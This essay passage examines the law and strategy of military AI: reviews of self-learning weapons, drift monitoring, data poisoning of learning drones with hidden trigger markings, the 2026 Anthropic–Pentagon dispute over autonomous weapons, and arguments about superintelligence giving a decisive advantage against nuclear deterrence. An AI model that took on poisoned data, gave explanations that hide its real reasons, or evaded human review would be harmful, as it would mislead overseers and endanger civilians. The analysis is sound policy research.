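Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method, and no outside body checks the results. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

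Reviewers can mostly judge whether a rifle is lawful from its design, and the lawfulness of its use then depends on the soldier who aims it. For a weapon that selects its own targets, the judgment also depends partly on the weights, so the lawyers need the testers' findings. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long advised states to review a weapon again if they modify it after its first review. A drone that learned on its own to recognize a new kind of target would have modified itself, possibly without anyone at headquarters knowing that a review was due.

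### Four ways to keep an approval valid

The simplest answer is to freeze the weights before testing and keep them frozen in the field. The weapon used in combat is then the same one that passed the tests, and engineers can reproduce its failures. Military language models already work this way. According to undisputed evidence in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, deployed versions of Claude are static. Anthropic cannot update one like ordinary software, so it trains a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

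A weapon whose weights are frozen can still go out of date, as Maven's detectors did in the Philippines, so an approval based on summer pictures is poor evidence of how it will perform in December. Even with frozen weights, a system that keeps notes will behave differently as it adds to them, so testers would have to freeze the notes too, or test them.

Armies can instead update the weights often and test each update before release. This fits the directive best, and it is roughly what the engineers behind the self-flying F-16 did overnight, with safety pilots aboard in case they were wrong. It works only if the tests measure the right errors. Imagine a drone that has just learned about striped trucks. The testers run the old and new weights on 900 pictures of military trucks and 100 of buses:

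| | Trucks recognized (of 900) | Buses mistaken for trucks (of 100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 810 | 1 | 90.9% |
| New weights | 855 | 5 | 95.0% |

The update clearly improves overall accuracy, but the middle column matters most legally, and errors there rose from one to five. That increase could be chance in so small a sample, and testers need thousands of buses to be sure. Running stored pictures through a classifier takes minutes, but pictures of the enemy's newest trick are scarce and trials of the whole weapon are slow, and the trick keeps working in the meantime. In the simple model of the adaptation cycle, a couple of days of checking can be worthwhile when hurried answers are often wrong, but not against an enemy who changes every two days.

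A more permissive scheme lets the weapon learn on board within limits that learning cannot alter. Separate code might confine a drone to one area, stop it after two hours and restrict it to a fixed list of target types. DARPA asked its lifelong learning teams for such limits.

A fixed limit on a learning weapon is reliable when an instrument outside the model can check it, as a satellite receiver checks position. With a limit such as "attack only military trucks", the only thing on board that can identify a military truck may be the model that is learning. If that model gradually learns to classify school buses as military trucks, the drone will hit a bus while still following the limit. So it seems reasonable to let a drone learn to fly better in gusts inside a fixed area, since testers can work out roughly the worst that could happen. They can't bound the worst case in the same way when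 a drone learns what to attack.

Engineers who monitor for drift expect the weapon or its surroundings to change and try to detect when performance drops. They compare pictures from the field with those used in testing, track how often people overrule the machine, and withdraw it when the figures pass a threshold. Comparing pictures quickly detects a visible change such as snow, but it can't detect that white vans that used to carry bread now carry ammunition, because the vans look the same.

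Operators could eventually discover the problem with the vans by counting confirmed mistakes, but only after the drone had hit civilian vehicles. If the share of a drone's attacks that hit civilian vehicles rose from 1 to 5 per cent, there would still be a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that its next 20 attacks included no such mistake. Some drones never report what they hit.

Monitoring also requires staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly excuse this. In February, the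 Pentagon division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts and, according to the report, was unlikely to fill the rest.

For a weapon that chooses targets, the best available combination is probably weights that stay frozen in the field, tests of every new version that count wrongful attacks separately, and hard limits on where and when it can operate. This rules out learning on board, the one form of lifelong learning that would help against an enemy who changes within hours. That weakens the argument for racing, because part of the battlefield gain comes from a kind of learning that nobody yet knows how to approve.

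### What an enemy could teach it

Data poisoning is an attack on what a system learns. It does more lasting damage than an ordinary decoy, which wastes one missile, because what the system wrongly learned stays in the weights and degrades later decisions, perhaps on every drone that shares them.

The 2012 version of the directive covers a related danger. Its list of causes of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, includes enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. Such an enemy has to break in somewhere, for example to alter a contractor's training pictures. A weapon that learns in the field is easier to corrupt, because the enemy only has to arrange what it sees.

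Fast learning makes this worse. Suppose a drone keeps an estimate of how likely a certain kind of vehicle is to be military, and after each example moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen. After k examples staged by the enemy, the estimate has moved

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

of the way to where he wants it. For a slow learner with α = 0.01, ten staged examples move it about 10 per cent of the way. For a fast learner with α = 0.2, they move it 89 per cent. Neural networks don't learn this neatly, but the conflict is general. A system that learns a new paint scheme from a few trucks can learn a lie from a few trucks.

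Engineers can dilute poisoned data by mixing in old, trusted examples, or they can let the system learn from a new example only after a person or a different kind of sensor confirms it. Both methods slow learning. Testing is of limited help because well-made poisoned data may leave ordinary behaviour intact and cause errors only when a particular marking appears. A test set without that marking will not reveal those errors.

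### Whether common sense would help a weapon obey the law

The two rules of the law of war that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

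Distinction, the rule that attackers must tell civilians from combatants, depends heavily on common sense. A soldier who sees a man at dusk holding something long and thin, with goats around him, thinks of a stick. An ordinary classifier may score the outline as a rifle and have no way to take the goats into account. Common sense would give the machine a reason to doubt that the man is a fighter, and the rule requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It would also help the machine recognize a fighter who is trying to surrender, whose gestures may not resemble anything in the training pictures.

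Common sense would help less with proportionality. A machine with common sense could work out that a school is full at ten on a Tuesday morning. But the military advantage of destroying the bridge next to it depends on what the commander plans to do with the bridge, and knowing that takes situational awareness, which a drone may not have. Somebody then has to weigh lives against a bridge, and there is no common unit for comparing them. Experienced officers will disagree about many such cases, so testers cannot build a set of questions with agreed answers. A test of Petrov's judgement would have the same problem.

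There is also a way in which common sense could make things worse. A system that labels a plywood box a truck makes mistakes that an analyst can spot. A system with decent common sense makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain look sensible and may come with a sensible explanation. If a share e of its recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch a share c of those, the share that gets through is

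e × (1 − c).

Suppose the crude system is wrong 10 times in 100 and reviewers catch 90 per cent of its errors, so one gets through. The better system is wrong only 3 times in 100, but its errors are plausible and reviewers catch only 30 per cent of them, so about two get through. These numbers are invented, and the better system would let fewer errors through if reviewers caught more than two thirds of them. The directive does require an interface that trained operators readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status. But Scharre (2023) observes in his notes on the revised text that deep learning systems often have problems with transparency. A fluent explanation from the system does not solve this, because the reason a model gives may not be the one that produced its answer.

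A drone that has lost its radio link has no reviewer, so c is zero and every reduction in e is a gain. The legal case for common sense is therefore strongest where nobody is checking, and weaker at a headquarters where tired analysts approve a list. A lone drone with common sense is less bad than the same drone without it, but that doesn't make it lawful.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

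In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who decides whether a model is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

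President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these events as undisputed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the weapons limit by telling the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei wrote that the company based the limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail and was not second-guessing military operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

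The Pentagon replied that the limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them (Canadian Lawyer, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*). A spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Its deeper objection was to a supplier holding a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a limit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in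 operations.

That is a fair worry for a commander in battle. The claim that existing policy made the limits redundant is weaker. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, and a senior official can waive the review, so Anthropic's limit went further than policy did. The limit either restricted something the Pentagon might want to do or made little difference to it.

Michael's memo of 2 March also warned that Claude could "drift", degrading as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company could alter or disable the model during operations. The evidence went against him on both points. Deployed models do not change by themselves, Anthropic cannot access them, and the Pentagon's record did not explain why its own tests before deployment would miss drift or hidden biases. His worry would have been a much stronger objection to a model that kept learning in use.

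Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company was not a supply chain risk as defined in the law before her, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under a different law. That law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

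The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might train Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to two incidents: Claude had turned down requests from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. The California record makes both incidents look less serious. The researchers' agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The majority's argument about training does not depend on either incident,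 because any supplier of a large model decides in training what the model will tend to refuse, and buyers can only partly discover this by testing.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the California injunction still blocks the other designation and the wider measures that went with it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

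Michael gave no sign of settling. On the day Morse's article appeared, he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two in the court record. He also said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports these remarks, and also that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

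## When an edge in battle becomes a strategic advantage

A weapon that passes every test and legal review may still win engagements without making its owner stronger or safer. The argument for racing therefore also depends on its third claim, that battlefield gains add up to a lasting strategic advantage. The gains must be large enough to affect whole campaigns, and rivals must be slow to copy or counter them. The state's own forces must also be able to absorb the weapon, which usually means changing how they train, organise and fight.

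James Fearon, a political scientist, gives two examples from drone warfare in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Exploiting drones early helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances. Azerbaijan kept the territory. Ukraine also gained strategically by preventing a conquest, but its lead in drones did not last because Russia built its own.

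A brief edge can have lasting results if its owner acts at once. In 1940 France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, lorries, radios and aircraft, and Germany's edge was a new way of using them together. Other armies later learned the method, but by then France had fallen. A short lead is therefore worth most to a state willing to start a war while the lead lasts, whereas a state that only wants to deter attack needs a lead it can keep or renew.

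A new weapon may favour the defender once both sides have it. The machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. Fearon guesses that AI would have a similar effect if both sides used it to improve targeting, since troops have to expose themselves to take ground. If both sides' drones could recognise trucks under snow or paint, the side trying to advance would probably suffer more.

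### Why some military advantages last

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) explains the spread of military innovations by how difficult they are to adopt. Under his adoption capacity theory, an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive, has no civilian use, or forces an organisation to change its main task or the status of its elite. A cheap innovation with commercial uses spreads quickly, so being first gives less of an advantage.

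The difficulty of reorganising around an invention can matter more than the invention itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. But it was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it valued carriers mainly for aircraft that acted as spotters for battleships. The US and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

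Railways show how commercial use of a technology erodes a military lead. In the mid-19th century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move armies quickly. Its rivals then reorganised their own armies. No country could keep a lasting lead in the railways themselves, because companies everywhere were building them to carry freight. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have no civilian market and have proved unusually hard to copy.

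Horowitz did not claim to know which pattern military AI would follow, and the two abilities now seem to follow different ones. Machines have acquired much of their common sense through general models that companies train for civilian customers, and rivals can buy, download or imitate those models. Lifelong learning in weapons is harder to copy because it also depends on an organisation that rivals can't download. That organisation needs recordings of the enemy's equipment, secure ways to move them, people to test each update, and officers with permission to release it. Horowitz's examples of military AI without an obvious commercial counterpart fit this view. For instance, a swarm of military drones has to adapt when the enemy shoots some of them down, which a commercial swarm may never have to do.

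That would be good news for the leading state if it absorbed change well, but leading powers often struggle to see why they should change. Horowitz saw a warning sign when the US Navy chose a refuelling drone to support crewed jets over an armed drone based on the X-47B, which could take off from carriers and land on them autonomously. Project Maven met less resistance because sorting drone footage threatened nobody's status. In *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy*, a quick-response analysis whose findings are subject to change, Lewis and Vavrichek (2019) warn that overcoming resistance to new ideas can take decades. Seven years later, the head of the Navy was still dissatisfied with its progress on AI.

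In 2023 Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread between countries, and Allan Dafoe drew a related lesson from electricity. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces broadly but late, and favours countries with a strong industrial base in it. Industrialisation fits this description. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing in 1790, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 and India less than 2, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Few strategic advantages have been larger, but this one took more than a century to build, it rested on whole economies, and several rival states shared it.

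### How quickly AI capabilities spread

A rough measure of diffusion is how long an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and modify, takes to match the best closed model. A state that cannot build a frontier model can use the open one once it catches up. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on a general index of capability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

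The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models are Chinese, so the lag is also some evidence of how far China trails the United States.

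It is uncertain whether the gap is still narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index in October 2026. It also reports results on a test closer to common sense, which asks about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

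These estimates of the lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it also warns that they can overstate it when testers run open models through outside companies, which may serve degraded versions. Laboratories may also hold better models than they have released. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* explains that AISI tested models on specific cyber tasks and simulated networks, which is easier than attacking a defended military network. But even when doubled, the longest current estimate is 14 months, and armed forces often take longer than that to field a new system.

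### A lead in models and a lead in the field

Suppose a leading state has a new model at month 0 and takes 18 months to test it, fit it to its drones and train the crews. A rival matches the model at month 4 and needs only 12 months to field it, perhaps because its drones are simpler or its reviews are shorter. The rival's drones are ready at month 16, two months before the leader's. If L is the rival's lag in models, and a_R and a_L are the times the rival and the leader take to field them, the leader's lead in the field is

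L + a_R − a_L = 4 + 12 − 18 = −2 months.

The times of 12 and 18 months are invented, but changing the numbers shows what a lead depends on.

| Case | Leader fields at month | Rival fields at month | Leader's lead, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 16 | −2 |
| Rival takes 8 months to match the model | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Leader fields in 12 months | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Leader builds the model 4 months sooner, and the rival still matches it 4 months later | 14 | 12 | −2 |

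In the last row, building its model faster gains the leader nothing in the field, because a rival that copies the model also gets it sooner. If the rival were working independently and had its own model at month 4 anyway, the same effort would put the leader two months ahead. So the value of racing to build better models depends partly on whether rivals are copying.

Faster fielding helps in either case. A state could shorten the 18 months without adding risk by training staff and building data links in advance. It could also skip tests, but its errors would then reach the field sooner.

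Even a positive lead may not last as long as the table suggests, because a rival can make a weapon ineffective without copying it. If the leader is four months ahead but the enemy finds a paint scheme that fools its drones after one month, the lead lasts only about one month unless the leader can counter the paint. Lifelong learning would help with this, but it preserves the lead only while the leader adapts faster than the enemy.

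Cyber operations are different because there is little hardware to build. If both sides can put a new model to use within weeks, the leader's advantage lasts about as long as the rival takes to match its model, now perhaps four to seven months. That advantage could be large. Fearon thinks that a state able to disable an enemy's command systems while finding every intruder in its own could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, "at least in the short run". If both sides can break into each other's systems, neither can be sure that its own will work, which might make both more reluctant to attack.

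### The claim of a decisive advantage

Some writers expect AI to escape this arithmetic by giving the first state that develops it far enough a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine. Applied to the two abilities, the argument runs as follows:

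1. Common sense and lifelong learning remove the remaining barriers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.
2. AGI takes over AI research, so each generation builds the next one faster. The result is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.
3. The leader's small head start grows until no rival can catch up.
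4. Superintelligence produces weapons and defences that make rivals' nuclear forces useless.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the later steps in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that if an intelligence explosion followed, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. He expected superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he concludes that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He hoped the United States would then promise its rivals that it would stay out of their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return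 for limits on its spread.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out the conditions the first developer of superintelligence would need to gain a strategic advantage. Superintelligence would have to increase military power extremely rapidly or discontinuously. If the improvement were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep up, or interfere with the leader's project if they could see where it was heading. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman grant these conditions for the sake of argument, but argue that a race on those terms would be self-defeating.

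The claim about barriers can already be partly tested. In 2018 the manager of DARPA's programme called the lack of common sense perhaps the most significant barrier to more general AI. Models have since become much better at everyday reasoning and many other tasks, which gives his view some support. But people now most often name continual learning as the barrier, and nobody can show that it is the last one.

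Lifelong learning bears most directly on whether AI can take over AI research. Human researchers improve by remembering which experiments failed and why, and an AI that forgot this after each session would repeat the failures. Notes and scheduled retraining might be enough, though, so the AI may not need to update its weights as it works. Common sense would help it notice when an impressive result is really a bug. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents arguably already show the early stages of self-improvement. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Such a speedup would be unprecedented, so these forecasts are weak evidence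 of what will happen.

### Whether a small lead would grow

Whether a lead of a few months becomes insurmountable depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. Suppose, as a simplification, that capability is a single number and that a rival follows the same path four months behind the leader. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.6 times as capable as the rival. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is about nine times as capable after eleven and a half months, and the ratio is still climbing. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, the leader is only about 1.1 times as capable after three and a half years.

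So the dominance doctrine holds only if AI's help in building better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of each new improvement for long enough to matter, and if the supply of chips and electricity allows it. Supporters reply that AI would design and produce better chips too. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for years without agreeing.

The lags measured in 2026 show no sign of a runaway lead. The gap grew from three months to four on Epoch AI's general index and shrank in AISI's cyber tests. This is some evidence against the doctrine, because AI already does a lot of the coding in AI laboratories. But it doesn't refute the doctrine, which predicts acceleration only once AI does most of the research.

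The runaway also depends on the leader keeping its discoveries secret. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A rival that stole the leader's newest model would erase the head start and then accelerate at the same pace. Lifelong learning could make such theft more damaging. If a model stored everything it had learned in its weights, whoever stole the weights would get all of that learning too.

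Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country would get so far ahead in general AI that it could consolidate its lead before others caught up. But he made the point briefly, in a paper about narrow AI, when he thought general AI might be hundreds of years away.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, which a state has if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker's cities. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet no one can safely invade it. Better drones or a richer economy would not make an invasion safe.

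Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so the side that cares more about the outcome may get its way. To avoid such a contest, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them after launch.

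Destroying them means finding submarines at sea, missile launchers that move by road, and hidden stores of bombs. Aschenbrenner and other writers worry that advanced AI could do this by combining data from many sensors. Fearon objects that thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together, with no chance of a real test beforehand. Suppose a rival has 100 weapons, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

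0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9 per cent for each weapon, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90 per cent, which leaves a one in ten chance that at least one survives. In practice the chances are not independent. A single fault in the attacker's software could spoil the whole strike, and a single breakthrough, such as a sensor that made the oceans transparent, could expose every submarine. The arithmetic shows why an excellent system might not be good enough, but not whether AI could produce such a breakthrough.

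The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon lists several ways:

- Decoys multiply the targets that the attacker has to check or destroy.
- Commanders can choose routes and timings at random, for instance by tossing coins, which leaves no pattern to predict.
- Strict separation of command systems from outside networks makes hacking them harder.
- Missile submarines could move to large lakes if the oceans became transparent. Andrew Lim, who has written with Fearon on deterrence, suggests Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

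Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's argument that combining the sensor data for such a strike is computationally intractable, however good the computer. This argument may be weaker than it seems, because a problem that is intractable to solve exactly can still have good approximate solutions. But a state planning a disarming strike needs a nearly perfect answer.

Stopping the weapons after launch looks even harder. An attacker can add decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, and nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's country in advance. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields, which shows a determined state can get weapons past a large security service.

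Fearon's case is weakest on timing, because building decoys and moving submarines may take years, and he accepts that the speed of countermeasures depends on politics and organisation. A defender might have too little time if the leader made the extremely rapid leap described in Katzke and Futerman's conditions. But the leader would face delays too, since its new sensors and interceptors need factories, trained crews and exercises. If a rival can put out plywood decoy launchers faster than the leader can build a new network of satellites, the rival keeps its deterrent. Fearon's argument also applies only to well-protected forces, so a state with a few weapons at known sites has more to fear.

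Fearon has no countermeasure for an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He replies that if one may credit AI with any power that physics allows, nobody can say anything useful about policy. Rendall and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same uncertainty, writing that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to call a decisive advantage impossible, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Fearon has plausible answers to the specific methods proposed so far. A state that races for a decisive advantage is therefore betting that it will find a method nobody has described, or that it will reach a known one before its rivals can respond.

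Common sense matters in the search for mobile launchers because much of that work is telling real launchers from fakes. A system that notices missing wheel tracks would reject the crudest decoys. The defender can respond with more plausible decoys that have tracks, warm engines and a few soldiers, and can use AI to design them.

Lifelong learning would help a system that tracks missile launchers through years of peacetime, because the system could predict where a launcher will go next and check the prediction against later sightings. It would help little with the strike itself, because nobody can rehearse a strike against a real enemy, and the attacker would learn that the system had missed a launcher only when the enemy's missiles arrived.

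## Why governments fund these abilities

Governments fund common sense and lifelong learning in machines although nobody can show that either would give them a decisive advantage. They do so because they fear surprise, don't know what their rivals have, and hope that machines can do the work of scarce soldiers. They also face a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another. The agencies and firms that receive the money also have an interest in getting more. Most of these reasons already applied in 1983, when DARPA began its first large attempt to build machines that reason and adapt.

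### A radar that lost four aircraft

The United States created DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the agency's purpose has been to prevent surprise ever since. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for a new programme, describes a smaller surprise from a recent war that it does not name. One army had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to track aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, which had the same radar, sent its aircraft over the horizon in groups of four that then split in four directions at once. The radar aimed at the average position of the four, where there was no aircraft, jittered around that point and lost them all.

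The logic of the solution was simple, but nobody at the front could program it. Engineers at home had to recreate the trick, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radars. Even in a rush, this took several days. A destroyer crew facing a low-flying drone in 2026 has much the same problem.

DARPA concluded that computers with "inflexible program logic" were of limited use against an enemy who does something new. It proposed a programme costing about $600 million over its first five years, guided by three military applications: a vehicle that drives itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help manage a carrier group's battles. Most of the budget for the first three years was for the underlying technology and shared research facilities. The plan relied heavily on expert systems, programs in which engineers write down human expertise as rules. These systems were to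 combine practical knowledge, common sense and specialist knowledge. Because people could change the rules quickly, DARPA expected the systems to cope better with new enemy tactics. It therefore hoped to get both common sense and lifelong learning from expert systems, though the people editing the rules would have done the learning.

Fear of surprise explains the programme's content well, but it is a weaker explanation for why Congress funded it in 1983, since radars had been fooled before then.

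### A rival in Tokyo

Japan had just announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for AI. According to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the DARPA plan of the same name, many in Congress found this more alarming than the Soviet Union. Japan was an ally, but they feared that the United States would lose its lead in a technology that both its economy and its weapons depended on.

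Uncertainty of this kind favours spending even when the evidence is thin. Suppose a programme costs C and being overtaken would cost L. Let p be the chance that the rival will succeed, and s the chance that the programme would then prevent the loss. The programme is worth its price if

p × s × L > C.

If C is $1 billion, L is $100 billion and the programme is certain to work, a 1 per cent chance of Japanese success is enough to justify it. Roland and Shiman mention a failure rate of perhaps 85 per cent for DARPA's projects. With a 15 per cent chance that the programme works (s = 0.15), the chance of Japanese success, p, has to exceed about 7 per cent. Nobody in 1983 could have shown that it was lower than that. But the figure for L is invented, as were the losses that officials had in mind, and a large enough invented loss can justify any programme by this calculation.

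The fear turned out to be mistaken. A New York Times report from June 1992, reproduced by San José State University, says that Japan had spent $400 million and missed many of its goals, and that its computer industry did not want the technology. Over the same decade the American lead in AI and software engineering grew, according to Roland and Shiman. The American programme deserves only part of the credit, because some of its supporters thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong approach from the start. By then the Japanese project had provoked spending elsewhere. *Project START* lists a research consortium called MCC in the United States, ESPRIT in Europe and Alvey in Britain.

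There is also evidence that DARPA used the threat as a sales argument. A draft of May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside danger, but still called the programme "a fifth generation activity". Roland and Shiman describe Japan's project as both a threat and a means of getting money from the government. An official can sincerely believe in a danger and still exploit it. But if the rival named in a proposal can change while the research stays much the same, the rival probably did not determine the research.

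### What Strategic Computing delivered

By DARPA's own accounts, which Roland obtained through a freedom of information request, the programme cost $1.0 billion by 1993. Its results were uneven.

| Part of the programme | What DARPA wanted | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | A general system that could serve many applications | Useful narrow systems, no general one |
| Machine vision | A general ability to interpret scenes | Progress on particular uses only |
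| Speech and language | Machines that understand spoken and written English | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |
| Self-driving vehicle | Travel without a driver | Cancelled, though research vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University continued |
| Pilot's Associate | A computer assistant in the cockpit | Some useful components, then cancelled |
| Naval battle management | Faster planning for a fleet | Two expert systems that the navy used |

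Expert systems and vision were the parts of the programme that most needed common sense, and Roland and Shiman call them its greatest disappointments. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) adds that a vision system built for navigation could not be adapted for use in a factory, and that more computing power did not solve the problem, though researchers had hoped it would. The programme's machines stored and retrieved data very well but came nowhere near people at learning, judgement and recognising patterns.

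The programme also tested whether machines could replace scarce soldiers. In 1983 the United States expected to fight larger Soviet forces, and the plan says that smarter weapons would have to hold out against "superior numbers". It also lists the large command staffs that faster wars had produced as a problem. The machines did little for soldiers at the front but reduced the staffs' work. A late addition called DART used expert systems to plan the movement of troops and cargo. It cut planning that had taken days or weeks by hand to hours, and in 1990 it helped move the US Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that this alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI, but they give no calculation. In the Iran war of 2026, Transportation Command's clearest reported savings were again in staff work.

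### Who gained from the promises

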